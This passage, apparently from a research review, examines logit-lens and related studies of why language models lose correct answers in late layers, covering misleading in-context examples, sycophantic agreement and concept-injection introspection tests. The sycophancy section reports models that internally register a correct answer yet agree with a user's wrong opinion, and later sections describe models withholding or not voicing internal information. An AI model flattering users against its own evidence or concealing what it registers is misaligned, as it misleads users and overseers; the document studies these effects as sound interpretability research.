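To see what happened next, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to about 100 wrongly answered prompts and measured the gap

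Δp = P(the model's answer) − P(the correct answer)

before and after the parts of each layer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap widened by about 4 percentage points at the second-to-last layer's multilayer perceptron, 9 at the last layer's attention and 8 at its multilayer perceptron. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last multilayer perceptron accounted for about 7.5 points and the last layer's attention for only 0.2. The larger and instruction-tuned models showed a similar pattern.

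The gap doesn't establish that the correct answer is suppressed, though Datta and colleagues describe it that way. They included only wrongly answered prompts, so the gap had to be positive at the end. It also grows whether the correct answer falls or a rival rises. In Qwen, the last layer raised the probability of the usual answer, "1", by about 30%, which suggests that a rival's rise caused much of the loss. The same increase presumably gives Qwen the right answer whenever the count is 1. Comparing these prompts with correctly answered ones would show whether the late layers suppress the correct count or just boost "1".

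Their interventions used activation patching. In one pair of prompts, the clean version asks for the number of a's in "apple" and the corrupted version asks about "ada". The researchers patched one component's output from the clean run into the corrupted run and measured how far the clean prompt's answer recovered its lead, Δ, over the other counts:

restoration = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted)

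A score of 1 (100%) means full recovery, and a negative score means that the clean value made the result worse. Scores below 5% were scattered over many attention layers, and no single layer stood out as the route by which the count reached the answer position. One attention head near the end of Qwen2.5-3B had a consistently negative score, around −10% to −15%. This is some evidence that a late component suppresses the correct count, but it comes from one head, and the method used only pairs in which the model favoured the correct count on the clean prompt. The researchers didn't switch off the late components on wrongly answered prompts to test whether the model would then give the correct count.

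The probes may also have detected something simpler than a count. Longer words tend to contain more of any given letter, so a probe can do well by detecting length. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on 16 open models with predictions from simple features of the word, such as its length and which letters it contains. On counting tasks, the probes beat those predictions only after the researchers chose words so that length, repeated letters and the queried letter did not help predict the answer.

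They also placed each word in a sentence that contained no question about it. Probes could still identify properties such as the first and last letters from the word's own tokens. About 70% of the signal beyond the simple features was already in the token embeddings, before the first layer. Spelling information that a probe finds in a word's tokens is therefore not necessarily the answer to a question.

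When the prompt asked the question, a late signal appeared at the answer position, and it was stronger in larger models. For the last letter of a word, the probe on Qwen3-0.6B beat the simple features by 26 percentage points at the answer position and by 31 at the word itself. In the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, the margin was 43 points at the answer position and 34 at the word. In small models, then, some of the information may never reach the answer position in a usable form. If so, the late layers have no usable information there to suppress.

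### Misleading examples

The best-known finding of late loss comes from Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt's *Overthinking the Truth* (2023). They gave models examples with consistently wrong labels, such as positive reviews labelled "negative", and asked them to classify a new text. They used the logit lens on eleven models and fourteen datasets. For two-way tasks, they counted a label as chosen when its probability was above its median across the dataset, so a constant preference for one word could not produce the result.

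In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and with wrong examples. Then it kept rising with correct examples and fell with wrong ones. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the two curves separated between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. The researchers compared full models with models whose later layers they had set to zero, all with wrong examples:

| Model | Last layer kept | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, stopped early |
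|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 16 | 37.4% | 47.7% |
| GPT2-XL | 30 | 42.0% | 44.6% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32 | 45.2% | 46.1% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so only the GPT-J gain is large compared with the noise. With correct examples, stopping GPT-J early lowered its score by 1.5 points.

Most of the accuracy loss in GPT-J came from attention. Removing only the late attention heads raised accuracy to 47.6%, while removing only the late multilayer perceptrons raised it to 38.0%. Halawi and colleagues identified five heads that attended to the labels of earlier examples from the same class. On a toy task, these heads raised the logit of the wrong label by 6.5 more than that of the correct one. Removing them reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with wrong ones by 38.9% on average, and barely lowered accuracy with correct examples.

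It's debatable whether the late layers' answers were mistakes. If every positive review in the examples is labeled "negative", continuing the pattern is reasonable for a model trained to predict text. The middle layers seem to follow the ordinary meaning of the labels. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", stopping early no longer gave accuracy above chance.

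Later work has confirmed the basic result. Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens and saw the same fall in other models. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) found that stopping early beat running the full model on most of its datasets when the context was harmful.

Liu reports a stronger case, in which Llama-3.2-1B read descriptions of dogs after eight examples all labelled "cat". The logit lens put "dog" above "cat" on nearly 100% of these descriptions at layers 9 to 11, but on none by layer 14. Replacing the attention outputs of five layers with those from a prompt with balanced examples recovered 89% of the lost probability, which shows that attention carries the influence of the examples. The middle layers may not have recognised the dogs, though, because a constant lean towards "dog" would also score 100%. With balanced examples,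 accuracy also fell, from nearly 100% to 49%, which fits a constant lean at least as well as it fits recognition. Testing the same layers on descriptions of cats would help to distinguish the two.

Researchers have found a similar pattern when a user states a wrong opinion. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) used the logit lens to track the probability of each answer option in such prompts, then patched late layers to test their effect on agreement with the user. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* suggests that the late fall does not occur in every model. It compared the lean in prompts where the model resisted the user with the lean in prompts where it gave in. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference peaked at 20.1 logits at layer 19 of 26 and ended at 8.9. In Mistral-7B, it fell from 6.6 to 3.5 over the last two layers. In Llama-3.1-70B, it was largest at the final layer.

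The peak shows only that the two groups of prompts were already far apart. The prompts where the model gave in may never have leaned towards the correct answer, so the peak does not establish the paper's interpretation that later layers override that answer. An intervention on Gemma-2-2B gives better evidence that these models register errors. Silencing a small set of attention heads raised agreement with wrong opinions from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual statements hardly changed (69% and 70%).

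### Present in the image, missing from the answer

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how many errors come from information that a model has but doesn't use. They asked two vision-language models, which take images as well as text, about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs. If a model calls a red traffic light green, either its representation of the image doesn't include the light's colour or the model failed to use that information.

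The researchers applied the logit lens to the vectors for the part of the image containing the object. At each layer, they measured how many competing values, such as other colours, ranked below the correct one. They combined the scores from all layers with a small classifier and used another measure to check that the model had located the object. Because the image comes before the question, these vectors can contain information about the image but not an answer to the question.

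Both kinds of evidence were present in 84.4% of the errors of LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0% of those of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Since the classifier can find evidence that isn't there, Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound. They added noise to the object and measured how often the classifier then found nothing:

lower bound = 1 − (share of errors with no evidence found) / (the same share after adding noise)

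For LLaVA, the first share is 15.6%, and the published bound of 77.5% implies that the second was about 69%. For Qwen, the bound is 61.0%. The bound assumes that the classifier finds nothing at least as often when the evidence is truly missing as when the object is noisy. This assumption could fail if a model has recognised a banana but not encoded its colour. The lens may still rank "yellow" high because bananas are usually yellow, whereas noise can hide the banana as well as its colour.

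Increasing the text tokens' attention to the object corrected 25.2% of the errors where the classifier had found evidence, compared with 12% of the others, which gives some support to the distinction. About three-quarters of the errors with evidence remained, so increasing attention to the object was often not enough.

"Encoded but not used" covers more than late loss. Information that the traffic light is red may stay at the image positions and never reach the position where the model produces its answer. Or it may reach that position, where the correct answer ranks first until later layers add something that outranks it. A lens at the last position would show a correct answer that later disappears only in the second case. A classifier that reads only the image positions doesn't distinguish between these cases.

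If two hidden states become more similar, that doesn't prove information was lost either. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared vectors for the two senses of words such as "bank". The vectors grew more alike in the late layers, while the resulting predictions grew further apart. Patching confirmed that the remaining differences determined the output.

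### How often the middle layers are wrong

Anyone who claims that a model knew an answer because a middle layer ranked it first also needs to count the cases where a middle layer ranked a wrong answer first and later layers corrected it. *Darkness Visible* (2026) gives the necessary figures for a 12-layer model on 204,800 tokens of text. With the tuned lens, the top token was correct at 19.0% of positions at layer 6 (counting from 0), 29.7% at layer 8 and 39.0% at the last layer. No earlier layer was more accurate than the last.

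About 47% of the tokens were correct at some layer and 39% were correct at the output, so around 8% were correct at an earlier layer but wrong at the end. Stopping at layer 6 would recover at most those 8%, but it would lose at least 20% that the later layers get right. In ordinary text, then, later layers correct far more predictions than they spoil. Misleading examples can reverse that balance, as they did in GPT-J.

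A bias in the middle layers can look like lost knowledge. Gupta and colleagues found that Pythia-6.9B's leading option on four-option questions kept switching in the later layers, with some preference for A in the middle layers. If the model finally chooses C, that preference looks like a lost answer when A is correct and like a corrected mistake when C is correct. A study that examines only wrong final answers will include the apparent losses but not the apparent corrections.

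### Choosing the layer afterwards

A researcher who searches all the layers for the correct answer will often find it by luck. If the yes/no leans at six layers were independent coin tosses, at least one would be right on 98% of questions. Neighbouring layers are far from independent, so luck has a smaller effect in practice. But the 47% in *Darkness Visible* still depends on choosing the best layer for each token after seeing the answer.

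Choosing a single layer for the whole test set inflates the result less, but still inflates it. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) measured this on models of brain recordings, not language. Choosing the layer by its test score instead of on separate data raised the best score by 0.034 on average, and by as much as 0.191, on a scale from 0 to 1. In 9 of 36 comparisons, it changed whether the best layer appeared to beat the output. The inflation was smaller for the spelling probes of Acharya and colleagues, between 0.001 and 0.019 per task.

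*Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) used separate data to choose layer 19 of a Qwen model. It also reports results for every layer, and they were high from about layer 16 to layer 23. High results across a range of layers are less likely to be luck than a high result at only one.

By these standards, Halawi and colleagues' GPT-J result is fairly convincing. They used one stopping layer for all fourteen datasets, and the 10-point gain is much larger than the inflation that Jeon and colleagues typically found. The 0.9-point gain for GPT-NeoX is small enough that the choice of layer could explain it. Their head-removal result is also less exposed to this problem, because they chose the five heads using the toy task and tested them on the other datasets.

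## Yes/no answers about concepts inserted into a model's activations

Researchers can sometimes use a lens to read a Yes that the model doesn't write. In the most closely studied case, they ask about the model's own activations. They add a vector for a concept such as bread to the residual stream, then ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. They know the correct answer because they control the injection, and the prompt is the same with or without it. In some open models, the evidence for Yes is strong a few layers before the end, but the model then answers No.

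Lindsey introduced the test on Claude models. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 both reported an injected concept and named it in about 20% of trials, with almost no false alarms. Later work on open models could also track how the answer develops over the layers, which that study's sampled answers couldn't show.

### Adding a concept and taking it away again

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model with 64 layers. They built each concept's vector by comparing the model's activations on prompts such as "Please talk about cats" and "Please talk about anything". A trial then had four steps:

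1. In the first user message, a researcher explains that they can inject "thoughts" into the model. A fixed reply follows.
2. While the model processes this first turn, the researchers add the concept vector in layers 21 to 42, or 33% to 66% of the depth.
3. They remove the vector. A second user message asks whether the model detects an injected thought in its previous message, and the researchers begin the reply for it with "The answer is".
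4. They read the probabilities of the next token, where yes or no should come.

The injection can still affect step 4 because it changed the keys and values, the stored vectors that attention reads from earlier positions. The researchers wrote the first reply in advance, so the model can't detect the injection from anything odd in its own text.

The prompt gives the chance of an injection as 50%, but it also contains the sentence "A concept has been injected into this message and the next, prefilled message." A model that took that sentence at face value would always answer yes, but Qwen almost never answered yes.

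### The answer at the output

With no further text in the prompt, the average probability of yes was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document that describes how later positions can read a model's earlier states, followed by the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of yes rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

If yes and no share nearly all the probability, these figures can be converted into leans with ln(P / (1 − P)):

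| Prompt | Lean without injection | Lean with injection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | −6.2 | −5.8 | 0.4 |
| With the document | −4.8 | −0.4 | 4.4 |

The document raised the lean by only 1.4 without an injection, but it made the injection's effect about ten times larger, so it did more than lower the threshold for saying yes. The conversion is rough because the published figures average over nine concepts and ten versions of each vector, and converting an average probability to a lean does not give the average lean. The 39.9% may be an average of probabilities near 100% for some concepts and near zero for others.

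### The curve over the layers

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the logit lens at the position after "The answer is", adding up the variants of yes.

| What happens | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Injection into the first turn | 21 to 42 | 33% to 66% |
| Yes begins to rise | about 48 | 75% |
| Largest gap between runs with and without injection | 58 to 62 | 91% to 97% |
| Sharp fall | last two or three | 97% to 100% |

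In runs with an injection, the probability of "yes" approaches 100% around layers 58 to 62. This probability is calculated over the full vocabulary, so "yes" is not merely the more likely of two unlikely words.

The injection's share of the peak depends on how high the curve is without an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues plot that curve, but in the text they describe only its gap from the injected curve, which is widest at layers 58 to 62. With the document, the gap at the output is 39.1 percentage points. The widest gap must be at least that large, so if the injected runs are near 100% at those layers, the runs without an injection can be no higher than about 60%. This limit is loose, because the injection would account for nearly all of the peak if those runs were at 5%, but the lens or the prompt would account for more than half if they were at 55%. Without the document, the gap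 at the output is only 0.1 points, which sets no useful limit.

Yes becomes readable at 75% of the depth, well after the last injected layer. In the models discussed earlier, the answers to ordinary factual and multiple-choice questions became readable between 47% and 80% of the depth. The late onset is therefore what one would expect of any answer the model has to work out, and does not by itself suggest a special process of self-inspection.

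Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald found a similar curve in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, they compared the ratio of P(yes) to P(no) in trials where the model denied an injection with the same ratio in runs without one. In the middle layers, the ratio was often 10 to 1,000 times higher with the injection, a shift in the lean of 2.3 to 6.9, and the increase then shrank in the late layers. An appendix gives the increase as a million to a trillion times, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Yes may also have remained less likely than No, because a very small ratio can still be below 1 after a thousandfold increase.

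### A general push toward Yes

An injection could make a model more likely to answer Yes to any question, even one unrelated to injections. Godet (2025) raised this objection in *Introspection or confusion?* after testing Mistral 22B. The answer changed with the injection's layer and strength in the same way for the question about injected thoughts and for a control question. He attributes the effect to confusion, which moves a model that would otherwise answer No toward Yes. *Introspection or entropy?* extends the experiment to 14 open models and traces the shifts to how confident the model was in its yes or no before the injection.

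The clearest support comes from Llama-3.1-8B. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected concepts at the tokens of one sentence and asked the model whether it had detected a thought there. In other runs, they made the same injection but asked factual questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. With the strongest injection at the first layer, the model's lean toward Yes rose by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the factual ones. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average. After subtracting the model's starting preference for No, the researchers got a detection accuracy of 97.3% at the first layer, but none of it was specific to detection.

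Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked control questions. With the accurate description of the injection, the probability of yes moved as follows across the different documents:

| Question | Example | Shift in P(yes), percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Answer clearly yes or clearly no | Is the Earth a planet? | under 0.2 |
| No agreed answer | Does pineapple belong on pizza? | up to 8.0 |
| Answer no, but often misjudged | Do snakes have eyelids? | up to 25.8 |
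| Was a concept injected? | | up to 39.1 |

The clear factual questions are a weak control because their probability of yes can barely change even when the lean changes a lot. If a model starts with a lean of −12, an increase of 4.4 raises the probability of yes from 0.0006% to 0.05%. The same increase raised it from 0.8% to 39.9% on the injection question. The commonly misjudged questions are a fairer comparison, and in several conditions they moved more than the injection question did.

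Random noise of the same size as the concept vectors raised the probability of yes by an average of only 0.24 percentage points over 16 kinds of prompt, compared with 21.1 for real concepts. So not every disturbance of that size raises the probability of yes much, but meaningful directions, unlike noise, could still push the model toward yes in general. When the prompt included a document of poetic reflections on salience, the model said yes 47% of the time without an injection and less often with one, which fits neither a general push toward yes nor detection of the injection.

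A general push toward "yes" explains the results less well in the larger models. When Lederman and Mahowald ran the logit lens on plain factual questions, injection mostly kept the ratio of yes to no at or below its normal level. But they also asked questions that copied the format of the injection prompt. With one strong injection at layer 30, Qwen3-235B said in 29% of coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Reports of an injected thought were more common than either at that layer, but some of them probably come from a readiness to affirm strange claims presented in this format. The lens curves don't cover the questions about hands and the cow, which match the injection prompt more closely than the factual questions do.

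### Detecting an injection and naming the concept

A general push can't tell a model which concept the researchers injected. In a second experiment, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues showed Qwen a numbered list of nine concepts, plus an option for no injection, and asked for the number. They reshuffled the list several times, so a mere tendency to say "love" wouldn't produce the right digit. They then removed the no-injection option from the results and measured the mutual information between the injected concept and the model's choice:

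MI = Σ P(i, j) log₂ [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

Here i is the injected concept and j the chosen one. A model that guesses at random scores 0 bits, and one that is always right scores log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. Each bit roughly halves the number of possibilities. At layer 62, the lens gave 0.61 bits without a document, which is like narrowing nine concepts down to about six, and 1.05 bits with the document on introspection, which is like narrowing them down to about four. The best of the 24 combinations of wording and document gave 1.66 bits.

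Accuracy varied by concept. With the introspection document, the lens showed the right digit 99.7% of the time for "programming" and 95.6% for "truth", but these two concepts also made up 75% of all choices. "Love" is a more convincing case because its digit appeared 38.9% of the time when love was injected and 4.8% overall. The lens almost never showed the right digit for "cats" or "bread", and the digit for "death" appeared less often when death was injected than on average.

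These results show that a trace of the concept reaches the position where the model answers, but not that the model recognises it as an injection. A leftover representation of love could draw attention to the line of the list that contains "love", and the model could then copy that line's number. The mutual information was highest for a prompt on which detection was at chance, which is odd if the model names a concept because it has noticed it. But across all 24 combinations, better detection went with better identification in Qwen (a correlation of 0.68). The two larger models tested showed no significant correlation.

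Lederman and Mahowald argue that detecting an injected concept and identifying it are separate. They injected 821 concepts into two models, Qwen3-235B and Llama. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of coherent replies, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Its wrong guesses were "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most frequent wrong guess, at 21.3%. The models' wrong guesses were common, concrete, pleasant words, whereas partial access to the concept's content should have produced guesses that resembled it.

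Three further experiments point the same way:

- The researchers made the model's first reply the concept itself, such as "Bread." instead of "Ok." This raised identification more than detection at every layer, and the models still reported no injections in runs without one.
- When the injection stopped at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often as before, but at later injection layers it mentioned the concept much less.
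- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into a reply. Right ones came later, after about 43 words at one layer.

Correct answers that appear late suggest that the continuing injection gradually steers the text toward the concept, and the model then names the topic of that text. This can't explain the results on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, where the injection had already ended. The two studies are compatible if a trace of the concept remains but the signal that produces the yes depends little on it.

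The identification curve also suggests that the last layers do more than add a No. It peaks at layers 61 and 62 and falls in the final two, even though the researchers had removed the no-injection option. A default answer that took probability evenly from all nine concepts would leave the mutual information unchanged. The curve may fall because the last layers flatten the whole distribution, which would lower the mutual information even if the ranking of the concepts stayed the same. Comparing the correct digit's rank at layer 62 with its rank at the output would test this.

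### Locating the injection

Hahami and colleagues found no specific detection of injected concepts in Llama-3.1-8B when they asked for a yes or no answer, but the same model could locate an injection. They listed ten sentences, injected a concept at one of them, and began the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, so that the model had only to fill in the sentence number. Accuracy reached 88%, compared with 10% for guessing, but fell to chance when the concept was injected after layer 8 of 32.

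This test doesn't favour Yes, and there is no default No to overcome. In a version with five sentences, the logit lens showed the correct number with 28% accuracy at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% from layer 20, which is 63% of the way through the model. Hahami and colleagues describe a plateau after that, with no late collapse. Godet had been sceptical but changed his mind after his own localization experiment worked in small models. He suggests that models may have trouble reporting an injection rather than detecting it.

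However, a model may not need much self-knowledge to locate an injection. When the researchers injected at layer 2, every attention head in the next layer increased its attention to the altered sentence more than to any other. The model could then complete the reply with the number of whichever sentence had the largest increase.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used one question to test whether a model could detect an inserted concept and locate it. They inserted a concept at one of ten tokens or at none, and the model had to give that token's label or answer "none". Averaged over six sets of labels, three models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families chose the right token in 44% to 66% of runs with an insertion and correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of runs without one. The researchers had kept only the concepts that worked best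 in earlier trials, so accuracy would be lower for a typical concept.

At the last position, the middle layers distinguished runs that would end in a label from runs that would end in "none". The location became readable in later layers, with a jump at layer 24 of 36 in the Qwen model. Zou and colleagues found 32 middle-layer attention heads in each model that influence whether it reports anything, and one or two later heads that influence which token it names. In one experiment, they combined the middle-layer heads' outputs from an injection at one token with the later heads' outputs from an injection at another. The models named the later heads' token in 38% to 40% of runs and the middle-layer heads' token in 3% to 5%.

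They also reset the first group to its values from a run without an injection, while the later heads kept their information about the location. The models then answered "none" much more often. A model can therefore answer that there was no change even when its activations contain the change's location.

### How wording and model change the result

The probability that the model answers yes depends heavily on how the researchers describe the injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested four descriptions, each with five different documents and with no document. They scored each combination by balanced accuracy, the average of P(yes) with an injection and P(no) without one, where chance is 50%. The accurate description with no document scored 50.1%. The highest score, 84.0%, came from asking only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and including a block of meaningless Latin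 text.

The question about salience is easier to answer without self-knowledge, because a concept the researchers have just amplified may well be salient. A false description, in which the researchers had retrained the weights to favour a concept, worked about as well as the true one with most documents and better with the introspection document (84% compared with 70%). The model evidently can't tell what kind of change the researchers made.

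The document that helped Qwen-32B so much lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score from 75.2% to 37.9%, largely because the model then reported an injection in 97% of runs that had none. Qwen2.5-72B scored 88.6% with the document, but other documents worked about as well. In both models the signal fell in the final layers, as it did in Qwen-32B.

An independent attempt on Llama 3.1 405B did not reproduce Lindsey's result. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection and named the concept in the same coherent reply. None of the 400 trials succeeded, and the model never reported an injection in the 80 runs without one. Weak injections left the replies coherent but without the concept, while strong injections produced gibberish that included it.

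The null result covers only two concepts and injections at layers 70 to 100 of 126, in a compressed version of the model. Lederman and Mahowald got their best results on the same model at layer 30, where it reported an injection in 31.7% of coherent replies. At layer 70 the figure was 4.3%, and at layer 80 the model named the right concept in only 0.7%. The null result is therefore mostly from layers where they also found little. It also concerns only written replies, so it leaves open whether a Yes was readable at a layer before the output.

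### Where the default No comes from

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced the "No" answer to specific parts of Gemma3-27B, which has 62 layers. They injected concepts at layer 37 and studied the multilayer perceptrons in later layers with transcoders, which are separately trained networks that split a perceptron's output into many small features. They picked out the 200 features that pushed the answer most strongly toward "No".

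These "gate" features are typically most active when there is no injection, and an injection makes them less active. When the researchers reset the gates to their normal values during an injection, reports of detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the lowered values into runs without an injection, the model reported detecting one in up to 25.1% of them. Removing the 200 features that pushed hardest toward Yes made no meaningful difference. In this model, then, an injection leads to a Yes mainly by suppressing features that favor No. Transcoders only approximate the model, but Zou and colleagues found a similar gate using the model's own attention heads.

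The gates also don't respond to just a single direction that favours Yes. Macar and colleagues took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between their vectors, and then its negative. If detection depended on one direction, at most one of the two could trigger it, but both did in 23.3% of pairs.

Post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, seems to create this arrangement. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect an injection in 42.3% of runs without one and about 40% of runs with one, so its answers didn't distinguish the two cases. For OLMo-3.1-32B, the researchers could test a checkpoint from each stage. After training on example replies, the model still reported injections more often in runs without one. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, was the first stage after which it reported them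 more often in runs with an injection, by 9.8 percentage points. When the researchers repeated this training with the preferences reversed, reports were 21.8 points less frequent with an injection than without.

The same stage of post-training brought both the reliable No and the ability to depart from it, which counts against the simple view that a base model already detects injections and post-training teaches it to deny them. But interventions related to refusal also raise the rate of correct reports, which suggests that learned denials suppress some of them. A constant vector, trained on 400 concepts and then added in every run, raised detection on 100 other concepts by 74.7 percentage points without any false alarms. The vector is identical in runs with and without an injection, so it can't supply the answer, and the information must already have been present in the model.

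It is unknown whether these gates cause the late fall in Qwen-32B. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues consider it plausible but haven't tested it. Gemma's strongest gate is at layer 45, or 73% of the depth, which is about where Yes begins to rise in Qwen. If depths are comparable between the two models, that gate comes too early to explain a fall in the last 3% of Qwen's depth, although Gemma's weaker gates continue up to layer 61 of 62.

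### Injected thoughts and unusual prompts

A model could report an injection because it detected something unusual, without detecting that the change was internal. In Lindsey's design, the unusual thing is always an internal change. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separated the two by adding a condition that put a strange line in the prompt, such as "You are obsessed with X", and left the activations unchanged.

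Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B distinguished injections from normal runs about as well as Lindsey's models had. But when they could answer only "injection" or "no injection", they also reported injections for the strange prompts. The researchers then added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and favoured "injection", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also failed to distinguish injections from manipulated text.

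Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular. They compare this sensitivity to a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector's length passes a threshold. Such a rule could detect injections reliably without representing the model's own state as such.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that a strange prompt changes the activations too, so a model might detect the change correctly and be wrong only about its source. Singh and colleagues accept that a real monitor could make this mistake. Their result shows that success on the two-way question isn't evidence of self-monitoring, but it doesn't show that the models have none.

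### Three readings of the rise and fall

The curve in Qwen-32B has at least three explanations, and they make different predictions.

| Reading | Prediction for the curve | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed self-knowledge | Yes rises only with an injection and only on questions about it, until specific late components push it down | The late fall appears in five models, but neither team that observed it intervened on the components responsible |
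| General shift toward Yes under uncertainty | Yes rises equally on any question with a similar starting lean | True of the output in Llama-3.1-8B, but false for factual questions in the two largest models. The lens curves don't compare questions with matched leans |
| A trace the model doesn't recognise | The concept is readable whether or not Yes rises, and a concept planted in the text gives a similar curve | The concept was readable in all 24 conditions, at 0.52 bits or more. Singh and colleagues tested planted concepts only at the output |

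The general shift accounts for the yes/no results in small models and probably for part of those in larger ones. It can't explain how a model picks the right concept or the right sentence. A persisting trace explains both with few assumptions, and some trace must exist for the injection to have any effect after its removal. But a trace of the concept "bread" alone doesn't explain why Yes becomes more likely when the question is about injections. Something else has to link the trace to Yes, and a general signal that the earlier text was unusual would be enough.

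Suppressed self-knowledge is the interpretation that requires the most evidence. The gates in Gemma and the trained constant vector are good evidence that this model has information about the injection that it usually doesn't report. They are much weaker evidence that the information is about the model itself, since a signal for anything unusual would pass through the same gates. Running the lens on prompts like those of Singh and colleagues would help to distinguish the two. If Yes also rose toward 100% near layer 60 when the text was strange but nothing was injected, the curve would be evidence of an irregularity, not specifically of an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues list this as an open question about their result.

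## What makes content available for the model to say

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reported injected concepts far more often when its prompt included a document about introspection, so a model's output depends on the context as well as on what its vectors hold. Content is sayable if the model holds it in a form that lets the model name it when prompted. Sayability is a disposition, like solubility. Content can be sayable even if nobody asks about it, just as sugar is soluble even if nobody puts it in water.

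Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe the Jacobian lens as a way to find what a model is poised to report if asked. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) likewise treats each token's lens vector as a direction tied to the model's disposition to say that token. But the lens only estimates this disposition. Testing it requires asking the model and checking that the answer comes from the stored content, not from rereading the prompt.

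### Oranges in a sentence about a painting

Content can be available for the model to say even when the model is about to say something else. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the Jacobian lens at "ook", a fragment of "crookedly". "Orange" ranked first across a range of layers, and "lemon" was sometimes near the top. Words for the mental task, such as "imagine", "thinking" and "focused", also appeared. In the final layers, the readout switched to "edly", the next fragment to copy.

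The researchers repeated this with many concepts and sums. Without an instruction, the target almost never ranked first in the readout. When the model was told to think about the target, it ranked first in a substantial share of trials, and this share tended to be larger in larger models. Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant lowered the share, but not to zero. Mentioning the concept in the prompt worked nearly as well as asking the model to focus on it, and the concept appeared in the readout about as often after "do not think about it" as after a mention. Some of the effect is therefore priming by a word in the prompt. In his commentary, Nanda reports moderate success with the same experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B.

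The model can also leave a reaction unsaid. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then started its reply for it with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" stood out in the lens right after "Option A" or "Option B", but the model still argued for the rejected option in 88% of cases. The researchers describe this as an internal objection that the model doesn't voice.

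Neither experiment shows that the model could say the content, because nobody asked it to. If asked what it was concentrating on, the model could have answered "citrus fruits" from the instruction, without using anything stored at "ook".

### What a probe detects and what is true

A probe can detect a property that the model cannot name. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a piece of JavaScript, asked it to imagine that the code was in Python, and compared two measures. One was the lens score of "python", and the other was a probe for real Python code, from which they had removed the part that lens vectors could account for. They ran similar tests on verb tense, part of speech and capital letters, with 24 examples of each.

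The instruction to imagine typically raised the lens score of the property's name by several standard deviations but left the probe's score within about one standard deviation of its baseline. Text that really had the property raised the probe's score by three to six standard deviations. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense moved the tense probe's score by six standard deviations while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking.

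The Python example also shows that content can be available for the model to say without being true. "Python" was high in the readout, but the code was JavaScript. A model that named the language from that readout would be naming what someone had told it to imagine. A model's account of its own reasoning can also be false. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work from Anthropic in which a model's description of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them.

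Most of what a model represents may never correspond to a word in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's vectors into features, then checked how many features lined up with just a few lens vectors. A feature for numerical limits did. It was active on phrases such as "strictly positive", and "limit" was among its top words in the lens even though "limit" was not a likely next word in the text. Features that didn't line up tended to be for bookkeeping, such as marking the first digit of a page range in a citation. The features that lined up, not counting those that simply promote the next token, peaked at about 15% of all features.

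### Changing which sport the model names

The simplest test of report is to ask the model to think of something and then name it. Gurnee and colleagues used fourteen categories, including sports, countries and animals. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it in one word, and read the lens at the colon just before the answer. "Soccer" ranked high in a late layer of the middle band, and the model answered "Soccer". Across the categories, the lens usually ranked ten candidate answers in much the same order as the model's final logits, and the match was closer in later layers.

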